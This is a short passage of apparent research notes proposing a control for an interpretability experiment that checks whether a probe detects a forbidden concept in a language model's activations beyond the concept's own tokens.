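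Random spans from the model's answer could show whether forbidding a concept raises the probe's score beyond the concept's own tokens. Spans from "Describe an arctic environment" would not help, because this text comes before the instruction and has the same activations in every condition. The researcher could compare prompts that forbid the concept with equally long prompts that forbid an unrelated one, averaging spans at the same positions in the answer. She should give the model the same answer after both prompts, so that differences in wording cannot affect the probe. A higher score when the concept is forbidden would be evidence that the instruction has a lasting effect. If the scores were equal, the high averages would probably come from the concept's name and nearby tokens.
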